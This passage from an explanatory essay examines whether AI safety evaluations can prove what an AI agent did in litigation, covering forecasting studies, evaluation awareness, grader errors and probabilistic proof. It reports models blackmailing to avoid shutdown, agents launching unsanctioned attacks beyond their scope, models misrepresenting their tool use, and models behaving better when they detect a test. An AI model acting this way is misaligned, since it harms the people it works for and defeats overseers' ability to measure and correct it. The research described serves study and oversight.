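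| Florida state court, Highlands County | The state's own suit | Florida's version of Daubert, in force since 2019 |
| State courts in Arizona, Arkansas, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia | Attorney general suits | Daubert or a close equivalent |
| State courts in Idaho, Iowa and Montana | Attorney general suits | The state's own reliability rule, with a looser or narrower role for the Daubert factors |

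California is therefore the only state in the table where general acceptance can decide the matter. OpenAI has reason to want model-graded scores and profiles argued in San Francisco, and plaintiffs there have reason to rely on plain counts. The choice of court matters less in Florida, because state and federal courts would both apply a form of Daubert, though the Florida statute lacks the 2023 federal wording on the burden of proof. OpenAI moved the state's suit to federal court in July 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* describes the state's attempt to have it sent back. By 28 September the attorney general was again filing in the Highlands County court, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

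Press and legal coverage of these suits up to early December 2026 reports no decision on whether an AI evaluation is admissible, though it may have missed one, since trial judges' evidence orders often go unreported. The reported rulings concern earlier stages. In April, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, sue OpenAI alongside a separate state case over her death (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Another order required OpenAI to hand over a user's chat logs (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

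The chatbot suits differ from the invented case because the parties can usually read in those logs what the model told the user, so plaintiffs do not need a test rate to prove it. They need evaluations for other questions, such as whether the design is defective or whether OpenAI tested it adequately. In the Soelberg ruling, Judge Richard Seeborg described one issue as whether the model "encourages—rather than safeguards for—delusions, paranoia, and third-party harm". This issue concerns how the model generally behaves, so running the same model through several hundred conversations with simulated delusional users would produce evidence that fits it. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the behaviour caused the deaths.

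Whether such evidence fits also depends on unsettled legal questions. OpenAI told a Florida federal court in October that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court had allowed product claims over another company's chatbot because they concerned specific design features. If OpenAI wins this argument, a test showing a design defect may have no claim to support.

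The attorney general suits would survive that outcome better. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the central allegation that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The states also dispute the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", according to Bernard and Hendrix. When a company makes a broad claim about how its product behaves, broad evidence of that behaviour becomes relevant. A behavioural profile would probably fail as proof of what a model did on one night, but it would fit this dispute much better, provided the states' expert could show that the scenarios resemble what customers ask and that the grading is sound.

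## How well do evaluations predict behaviour in real use?

A judge who applies the Daubert test will want to know how often predictions from AI evaluations come true. This requires measuring the same behaviour before a model's release and again in real use, and developers hold most of the records of real use. The most informative comparison so far is OpenAI's study of its own models, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave in ChatGPT, then checked the forecasts against what happened.

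### Forecasts for ChatGPT

The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, they used the same grading model on users' conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates.

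Across 60 pairs of predicted and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's system cards have relied on a different kind of test, made up of prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. The two can be compared only on disallowed content, such as sexual material, where the new method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time and the older test 54 per cent, barely better than chance. Results from trick prompts collected by a claimant's tester would probably be similarly unreliable as forecasts.

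The correlation overstates how well the method predicts. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast of no change could also produce a high correlation. Williams and colleagues tested that forecast for GPT-5.4. Their own method was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. It did better where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of those 11 categories.

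The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, not 21-fold. This gives courts a good scientific reason to require substantial similarity between a test and an incident.

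The same graders produced both the predicted and the real rates, so agreement between the two rates doesn't show that either is accurate. The ChatGPT study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, the settings where an office agent works.

A claimant's expert could use published conversations to run a weaker version of the same test before any court has ordered the developer to hand over its records. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 per cent of the time.

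Rates also shifted while a single model was in service, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, though OpenAI was adjusting the model's instructions during that time. A rate can therefore go out of date even if the developer releases no new model.

Records of real use have their own weaknesses. Lin, Guo and Huang (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, examine company reports of self-driving car crashes and disengagements, when the automated system stops driving. Reporting requirements vary, as do how much and where the cars drive, so the reports support only limited claims about which system is safer. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a chatbot meets the company's goals, not whether it helps users check what it tells them.

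### Behaviour too rare to see in testing

Replaying conversations works only for behaviour that is common enough to turn up in the sample. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million will miss it about nine times out of ten.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample of queries to estimate the risk across a much larger number. They put each query to a model many times and estimate the probability, *p*, that it produces the unwanted answer. Most queries have a tiny *p*, and the danger lies in the few with the highest. For the riskiest query, −log *p* shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a *p* of 0.1 per cent and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 1 per cent, −log *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6.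 Two more falls of a third would give a *p* of about 4.6 per cent for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 13 per cent for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That accuracy helps a developer decide whether a model needs more work, but the margin is wide for evidence at trial, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean a true risk anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100. In a related test, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, which the parties usually dispute.

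Other researchers try to generate examples of rare misbehaviour directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing likely transcripts in which a model shows a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat the simple approach of sampling until real examples appear and then training a copy of the model on them. A lawyer could use such transcripts to show what a failure would probably look like, but would need separate evidence of how often it occurs.

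### Models that recognise a test

Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It classed at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It recognised the tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. It classed replayed conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones.

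*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a similar task with 746 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did best in its family. The scores depend partly on method, since just over 11 per cent of the variation came from which model had written the real-use conversations, a factor that should have had no effect.

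The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In one model, o3, the rate of such conduct fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often reasoned about being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced the misconduct, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested. The paper also calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

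Li and colleagues note that a model that is aware of being tested may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it detects that a simulated act has no consequences. The developer's lawyer can therefore argue that the model made the claimant's 12 transfers because it knew they were simulated, and the claimant's lawyer can argue that the developer's runs were clean because the model knew it was being watched. Neither lawyer can point to a standard correction for this effect.

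A transcript that never mentions testing doesn't show that the model was unaware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely state that they are in a test and are probably sometimes aware of it without saying so. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Searching transcripts for the word "test" checks only whether the model mentioned it.

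*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model's frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable. An expert who offers a confident opinion on similar transcripts should expect to be cross-examined about the evaluator's decision.

### Contrived scenarios

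The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, which tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs.

Critics objected that the researchers had blocked the easier ways out and placed the incriminating emails where the model would find them. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, argued in 2025 that research on AI "scheming" in general relied on anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions and described models in terms that assumed human motives. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial and reported no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

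The critics are right that the study does not establish how often such harm would occur in real use, because nobody knows how often an office agent comes across both a plan to replace it and the means to prevent it. But the study did show that many models would do something harmful that nobody had asked for, which gave developers a reason to check their own products. It also suggests that Claude Opus 4 may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. The model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The study did not assign the model's beliefs at random, however, so something else about those runs could explain part of the gap.

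### Tests in near-real conditions

In some of UK AISI's 122 cyber runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The people they approached were real, so the runs did not have the problem of an invented world. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 43 of the runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, both in one run (about 3 per cent).

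These figures are uncertain. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent, although the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty assume that they are. Even if they had been independent, one run in 35 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI says it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The limits on the agents were also partly implicit. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits, but AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents not to use their internet access in this way.

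UK AISI then built a simulation of similar situations, in which other models played the network and the people on it. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times with the developer's cyber filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, completed no attacks.

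The prompt for writing the scenarios described situations likely to bring the behaviour out. The 29.2 per cent therefore applies to difficult security exercises of a particular sort, and is not the share of customers' jobs in which GPT-6 Astra attacks somebody. The comparison between the models is sounder because they faced similar situations. But GPT-6 Astra remarked on the artificial surroundings more often than the other two models did, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the difference.

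OpenAI found the opposite ranking in realistic browsing and office environments, where GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions or excessive access. Both results may be correct, and a court that heard only one would be misled about which model is safer. For an agent that processes a firm's files, OpenAI's setting is closer to real use, although OpenAI has an interest in the result.

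### One sentence in the instructions

Souly and colleagues reran the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." With the same model, tools and task, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

The claimant's 400 runs omitted the instruction to ask before using outside services. Including it might not reduce the transfers as sharply as AISI's sentence did, but a judge now has a published example of why such an omission matters.

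Instructing a system to ask for permission may also work less well than expected. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs. Each time, an automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated that reply as approval. An office agent working at night may face the same situation if nobody is awake to answer.

### Errors by graders

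Petrova and Burden checked only one grader. Grading mistakes do the most damage when a grader is harsher on one model than on another, because a comparison then reflects the grader as well as the models. One example comes from tests of agentic misalignment that measured how often a model would let someone die or leak data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, as grader, counted about twice as many killings as it should have, and that the size of the error depended on which version of the model it was grading.

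Timing also affected the results. In one comparison, two versions appeared to differ by 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap was only 0.002 when the researchers measured both in the same session. If the claimant's tester ran the March release in one month and the June release in another, the developer could fairly ask for both to be run again together. It could also ask what happened when the grading software failed on a transcript. The researchers refused to report any rate in that case, because counting an ungraded run as harmless lowers the total.

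Even carefully designed grading can go wrong. Souly and colleagues validated their graders against human review, but the graders sometimes missed passages in which GPT-6 Astra described its surroundings as simulated. They caught more of these passages by having the grader read each message separately.

### The scoring rule

The choice of what counts as a success or a failure can greatly change an evaluation's result. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. Time horizon measures capability rather than propensity to cause harm, but the example shows that a defensible change in scoring can change an estimate more than twentyfold for the same model.

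The results of propensity tests also depend on how they are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures how often models give harmful answers by scoring each answer, discarding those below 50 for coherence and applying a cut-off of 30 for misalignment. Moving either cut-off changes the rate, and the paper describes both as design choices. It also reports increases in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 10 to 19 per cent counts as 0.10 and a rise from 80 to 89 per cent counts as 0.45, although both are nine percentage points.

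Souly and colleagues recorded several stages on the way to a complete attack. Some runs reached the time limit and were counted as having no complete attack, so the published rates are probably too low for those scenarios. In the invented case, the parties would have to decide whether a transfer is unauthorised if the agent first asked and received an automatic reply. A tester should settle such questions in writing before the runs begin. If the tester chose the rule afterwards, the other side will want to see the rate under each rule the tester considered.

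### What recorded reasoning adds

A model's recorded reasoning appeals to lawyers because it looks like a confession. Research suggests it has some value as evidence. Anthropic reports that the stated reasoning of its model Opus 4.8 is a good guide to what the model then does. Recorded reasoning can also reveal a plan that the final answer conceals.

Williams and colleagues found that forecasts improved only slightly when their grader could read the model's reasoning. The average error for misaligned conduct was 2.5-fold with the reasoning and 3.1-fold without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

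Recorded reasoning may also leave out what influenced the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that, across 15 models, the models more often stated the preference they were acting on when the cue came from the user than when it came through a tool. An office agent gets much of its information through tools, such as from files and error messages, so its recorded reasoning may be least complete in the cases where a court most needs it.

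A model's stated reason for an action is not necessarily the real one. GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified an attack on the ground that its surroundings were simulated. In one run, it concluded this partly because it counted 63 characters in a file fingerprint that had the proper 64. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model's stated reason may have been a justification rather than the cause. The model also sometimes attacked after concluding that the target was off limits, so an agent's acknowledgement of a rule is poor evidence that it obeyed the rule.

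Patterns inside a model are further from courtroom use. Heidari and colleagues looked for an internal signal of being tested in six models whose inner workings are public. They found one in every model, but its correlation with what the models wrote never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models it was no stronger than that of a signal chosen at random. When they artificially strengthened the signal in some of the models, those models mentioned testing more often. An expert could therefore say that the signal can influence what a model writes, but not that its presence in one transcript shows why the model acted.

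### Results that can support a prediction

The evidence is strongest for predictions of how often a fairly common misbehaviour will occur across many ordinary chat conversations, when testers use recent real conversations and check their graders. Even these predictions are commonly several times too high or too low, and the evidence comes mainly from one developer's study of one product. There is some evidence that evaluations can predict which of two models will misbehave more if both face the same situations, but the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the ranking may not hold for a different kind of work.

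There is little evidence that the rate of misconduct in scenarios written to provoke it is a good estimate of how often a system will misbehave with customers. There is even less evidence for using behavioural profiles this way, because none of these comparisons with real use tested whether a model's score on a trait such as honesty predicts particular acts. An expert's reading of a model's recorded reasoning may help explain a transcript, but no one has shown that it predicts behaviour in the next transcript much better than the model's conduct alone does.

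Both sides in the invented case could use the OpenAI method to test the agent in conditions closer to real use. The firm may still have the jobs it gave the agent in the weeks before the files disappeared. A tester could run those jobs again on the March release, with the instructions that applied that night, while another model simulates the outside servers. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding agents. A model that had to tell real endings from simulated ones chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as chance, and the replayed jobs showed rates of misconduct similar to the real ones. The simulation depended on detailed records, including the state of the code when each job ran. A firm that kept the jobs but no record of its servers' condition would have to guess whether the approved server was working.

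## What does a measured rate prove about one event?

Even if a tester measured an agent's rate of unauthorised transfers perfectly, in exactly the firm's conditions, the court would still have to decide what happened on one night. In the invented case, the court would also need to know how often the employee would have sent the files, which nobody has measured, before it could use the agent's rate to reach an answer.

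### Turning two rates into odds

The claimant's tester saw 12 transfers in 400 runs, or 3 per cent. Assume for now that the agent makes transfers just as often at the firm, that the employee would send the files out on 0.1 per cent of such nights, and that exactly one of the two did it. The probability that the agent sends the files and the employee does not is 0.03 × 0.999, or about 0.03. The probability that the employee sends them and the agent does not is 0.001 × 0.97, or about 0.001. The odds that it was the agent are therefore about 30 to 1, roughly the ratio of the two rates, which is a probability of 30/31, or 97 per cent.

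An agent that behaves properly on 97 nights out of 100 probably behaved properly on a night picked at random. The developer's lawyer may be tempted to argue the same about this night, but files left the firm, so either the agent lapsed, which is unlikely, or something even less likely happened. A lapse is much the more probable of the two.

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a belief, gives the general method. The odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one account than on the other. If A means that the agent sent the files, H that the employee did, and E is the evidence, then:

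P(A | E) / P(H | E) = [P(A) / P(H)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | H)]

P(A | E) is the probability of A given E. In the invented case, the two rates give the starting odds, P(A) / P(H), and E consists of facts about that night. Suppose the files went to a file-sharing site that the agent chose in 8 of its 12 test transfers, and that a thieving employee would choose the same site one time in 20. The likelihood ratio is (8/12) ÷ (1/20), or about 13, which raises the odds from 30:1 to about 400:1.

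An expert who invokes Bayes' rule has to show the starting probabilities and likelihood ratios. Schachtman Law's *A Bayesian Toehold in the New Reference Guide to Epidemiology* describes *Hernandez*, a case in which an expert claimed to have done a Bayesian analysis of what caused an illness but gave neither. The court excluded his opinion.

The numbers also need supporting evidence, and there is none for the employee's 0.1 per cent. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor had a mathematics instructor multiply assumed probabilities for features such as a blonde ponytail and a partly yellow car, and told the jury that the chance of another couple matching the description was one in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because nobody had shown where the individual probabilities came from. A judge could object to the employee's figure for the same reason.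 If the employee's true rate were 1 per cent, the odds against the agent would fall from 30 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Evidence that the employee had stolen files before might improve the estimate, but Rule 404 would generally exclude it.

The odds also depend on there being only two suspects, the agent and the employee. If an outside hacker were as likely as the employee to have taken the files, the odds that the agent took them would halve.

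### How far the test rate carries over

Let *r* be the agent's rate of misbehaviour in the test, *e* the employee's rate, and *k* how many times more often the agent commits the act in the test than in real use. The odds that the agent committed the act, rather than the employee, are roughly *r* / (*k* × *e*). The assumption most favourable to the claimant is that the agent misbehaves at the firm as often as it did in the test, which makes *k* equal to 1.

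| How much more often the test provokes the act | Agent's rate at the firm | Odds that it was the agent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more often | 3 per cent | 30 to 1 | 97 per cent |
| 5 times | 0.6 per cent | 6 to 1 | 86 per cent |
| 10 times | 0.3 per cent | 3 to 1 | 75 per cent |
| 30 times | 0.1 per cent | 1 to 1 | 50 per cent |
| 100 times | 0.03 per cent | 0.3 to 1 | 23 per cent |

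The sampling error that experts usually report matters much less than a difference between the test and the office. Across the 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 5.2 per cent, the odds that the agent did it are between about 17 to 1 and 52 to 1, so it remains the likely culprit. If the agent's rate were a hundred times lower in the office than in the test, the employee would be the likelier culprit.

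An error by a factor of 30 is plausible. The worst ChatGPT forecast by Williams and colleagues was too low by a factor of 21, so a test can understate how often a system misbehaves as well as overstate it. They replayed a representative sample of ordinary conversations, whereas the claimant made the approved server refuse the files in 300 of 400 runs. A test built around a provocation could easily be wrong by a larger factor.

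Jurors will not know *k*, so they should average the agent's possible rates, not the probabilities in the table. Suppose a juror thinks that factors of 1, 10 and 100 are equally likely. The average of the three rates is 1.11 per cent, which gives odds of 11 to 1 and a probability of 92 per cent. Averaging the table's probabilities of 97, 75 and 23 per cent gives 65 per cent, which is too low because it ignores that the leak is itself some evidence that the agent leaks often. The developer would reply that the 92 per cent depends almost entirely on treating a factor of 1 as a serious possibility. If the juror considers only 10 and 100, the probability drops to 62 per cent.

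### What 1,000 clean runs leave open

The developer's original runs blocked outside addresses, so they can't be used here. Suppose the developer repeats them on the March release with the addresses open and again sees no transfers in 1,000 runs. The agent's true rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.3 per cent, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent, so statisticians treat 0.3 per cent as the upper limit. The general shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

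At a rate of 0.3 per cent, a million sessions would include about 3,000 transfers. The developer would need about 3 million runs without a transfer to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

The upper limit is useful for deciding whether a product is safe enough, but it can mislead when a lawyer uses it to calculate odds. A rate of 0.3 per cent for the agent and 0.1 per cent for the employee gives odds of 3 to 1, so the agent would appear 75 per cent likely to be guilty despite the developer's perfect score. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen to be cautious may backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that using the shortcut to compare two risks can mix methods and produce incoherent results. That would happen here because the agent's rate is a worst-case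 figure and the employee's is a best guess.

The agent's rate is hard to estimate. Taking it as zero makes the agent's guilt impossible. Williams and colleagues avoid zeros by adding half an event to the count and one to the number of trials, which gives a rate of 0.05 per cent and a 33 per cent probability that the agent is guilty. A Bayesian who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely gets a rate of about 0.1 per cent and a 50 per cent probability of guilt. All three methods are defensible in general, but the choice between them moves the probability of the agent's guilt from zero to 50 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever is known about the subject instead of a formula that assumes no prior knowledge. For the agent, this could include records of earlier versions doing similar jobs.

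Judges should also ask experts what they mean by 95 per cent. If a tester repeated the 400 runs many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true rate. The figure describes the method, so it does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 1.7 and 5.2 per cent. Courts have made this mistake, and Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* reports that the statistics chapter of the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) criticises several frequently cited cases for it.

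A failure rate that is low for one customer can also produce frequent failures across all customers. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure across many uses as 1 minus the product of the chances that each use goes well. At 0.03 per cent a night, a firm that uses the agent every night for a year has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one transfer. If 10,000 firms use it, there will be about three transfers a night. Yet at the same rate, the probability in the claimant's own case is 23 per cent.

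### From a group to an individual

Courts have long struggled with experts who study groups but testify about individuals. The legal scholars David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin named this problem "group to individual" inference in 2014. They distinguish expert evidence about a general pattern, such as the conditions in which eyewitnesses tend to make mistakes, from evidence that a particular witness made a mistake. Good science on the pattern does not show that anyone can diagnose the individual case. Dawid, Musio and Murtas make a similar point in *The Probability of Causation* (2017), where they describe the relevance of medical studies to one patient as "at best indirect".

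With people, much of the doubt is about whether the individual resembles the group. Nobody can put the employee through the same night 400 times, so any estimate for the employee must come from other employees, who may be more honest or more desperate. This doubt almost disappears for an AI agent, because a tester can run the same version many times. It is still uncertain whether the test setting matches the night in question.

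A pooled rate can hide that doubt, but running each prompt many times, as Jones and colleagues did, can expose it. Suppose the 300 runs with the refusing server were 30 scenarios run ten times each, and 10 of the 11 transfers came from one scenario, in which the error message suggested trying another address. The agent would then have made a transfer in every run of that scenario and in only one of the other 290 runs, so the pooled rate of 3.7 per cent would not describe either case.

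If the firm's server produced that error message on the night, the case against the agent is overwhelming. If it produced an ordinary error message, the relevant rate is about 0.3 per cent and the odds are about 3 to 1. Because of the clustering, the tester has sampled only 30 situations, not 300, so the usual interval is also too narrow.

### Buses

An American civil claimant must prove a case by a preponderance of the evidence, which judges usually explain as more likely than not. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit, Inc* (1945), the highest court of Massachusetts rejected the reasoning that a probability above 50 per cent meets this standard by itself. A claimant whose only evidence is odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, would be relying on that reasoning.

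At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, a woman was driving along Main Street in Winthrop when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, which had the only franchise to run a bus line on Main Street. Its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 on a half-hour journey that used the street. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and the higher court agreed. Justice Spalding noted that private or chartered buses could also use the street. He held that the evidence had to produce "actual belief" in the minds of the people deciding the case, and that favourable "mathematical chances" were not enough.

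The claimant in *Smith* lost despite having more than a bare statistic, since the timetable put one of the company's buses on the road at about the right time. A claimant with only a test rate would probably lose under the same rule. An expert's figure of 97 per cent would be a harder case, because jurors might well believe it.

The law professor Laurence Tribe helped to make the blue bus case a standard puzzle in 1971. In the usual version, a blue bus injures someone, one company operates 80 per cent of the blue buses in town, and there is no other evidence. Most people are unwilling to hold the company liable, although they accept the testimony of an eyewitness who is right 80 per cent of the time. The psychologist Gary Wells confirmed this with mock jurors in 1992, using a case about a dog killed by a bus.

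The case for relying on the statistic is that courts would make fewer mistakes. If 1,000 firms lose files in circumstances where the agent is 75 per cent likely to be responsible, a court that always finds against the developer will be wrong about 250 times, and a court that never does will be wrong about 750 times. But the developer would bear all 250 mistakes, and the dishonest employees who caused those losses would never be held liable.

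Tribe argued that a claimant who brings only a statistic has usually either not looked for better evidence or found that it was unfavourable. A court can reasonably count the missing evidence against the claimant. This argument is strongest when the claimant could have kept the logs, and weak when the claimant is a customer of the firm who never had access to them.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence should be causally connected to the fact it proves. An eyewitness reports a blue bus because a blue bus was there, but the company's share of the buses is not causally connected to the accident. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed the related test of whether the evidence would have been different if the alleged fact were false. The claimant's test result does badly on both accounts, because the tester would have counted the same 12 transfers if the employee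 had taken the files.

The choice of file-sharing site is better evidence that the agent took the files, because the employee would probably have sent them somewhere else. The test runs are still essential, because without them nobody would know that the agent favours that site. A claimant should therefore use the runs to interpret some trace from the night, such as the destination, the time or a server error, rather than rely on the rate alone.

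American courts have sometimes divided liability by statistical share when no better evidence was available. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy recover from manufacturers according to market share, because nobody could identify whose pills each mother had taken. Those manufacturers had all sold the same drug. A developer and an employee have no shared wrongdoing of that kind, so a court would probably not divide the loss between them according to the probability that each caused it.

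Some scholars think that calculating probabilities misdescribes what juries do. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors compare the explanations the parties offer and choose the more plausible, with "no need to quantify the evidence". Here, one explanation might be that the server failed and the agent found another way to finish its job, and the other that the employee copied the files before resigning. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) defends probability against this account, but does not deny that comparing explanations is a more natural way to describe how lawyers talk about evidence. The two approaches may lead to similar advice in this case. The test runs make the first explanation credible, but details of what happened that night are needed to make it more plausible than the second.

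### Proof that a defect caused the loss

If the jury decides that the agent sent the files, the claimant in a product case must still prove that a defect in the agent caused it to do so. Either the agent or the employee sent the files, so those two probabilities add up to 100 per cent. But a faulty design and a failed server can both be causes of the same transfer, and Dawid and colleagues point out that the probabilities of several causes can add up to more than 100 per cent.

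In an imaginary trial, 30 per cent of people with a headache who take aspirin recover, against 12 per cent of those who don't. Ann can use this result to decide whether to take an aspirin for her headache. If she has already taken one and recovered, the result does not show whether the aspirin was the reason, because she might have recovered without it, and nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the pill.

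The trial does put limits on the answer. If the relative risk, the rate with the cause divided by the rate without it, is *RR*, then the probability of causation is at least 1 − 1/*RR*. Ann's relative risk is 30/12, or 2.5, so the probability that the aspirin cured her is between 60 and 100 per cent. The common claim in court that a relative risk above 2 proves causation on the balance of probabilities is based on this lower limit. A relative risk below 2 doesn't disprove causation, because only the lower limit drops below half.

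This method suits AI agents well. Suppose the alleged defect is that the agent looks for another route when a server refuses its files. The tester repeats the 300 runs with a version that stops and reports the error, and the number of transfers falls from 11 to 3. The relative risk is 3.7, so if the agent sent the files during a server failure, the probability that the defect was a cause is at least 73 per cent.

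Those counts are small, however, so a standard 95 per cent interval for the relative risk runs from about 1 to 13. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) notes that this statistical uncertainty adds to an uncertainty that even the best group data cannot remove. The statistical uncertainty is easy to reduce with software, which can be run many more times. If the same proportions held over 3,000 runs of each version, the interval would be about 2.5 to 5.5, and the lower limit on the probability of causation would stay above half.

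The calculation also assumes that whatever put the agent in the faulty condition did not itself affect the risk. This is reasonable in a test, where the tester decides which version runs. A comparison between customers would be less reliable, because firms with unreliable servers may be more likely to switch on the alternative route.

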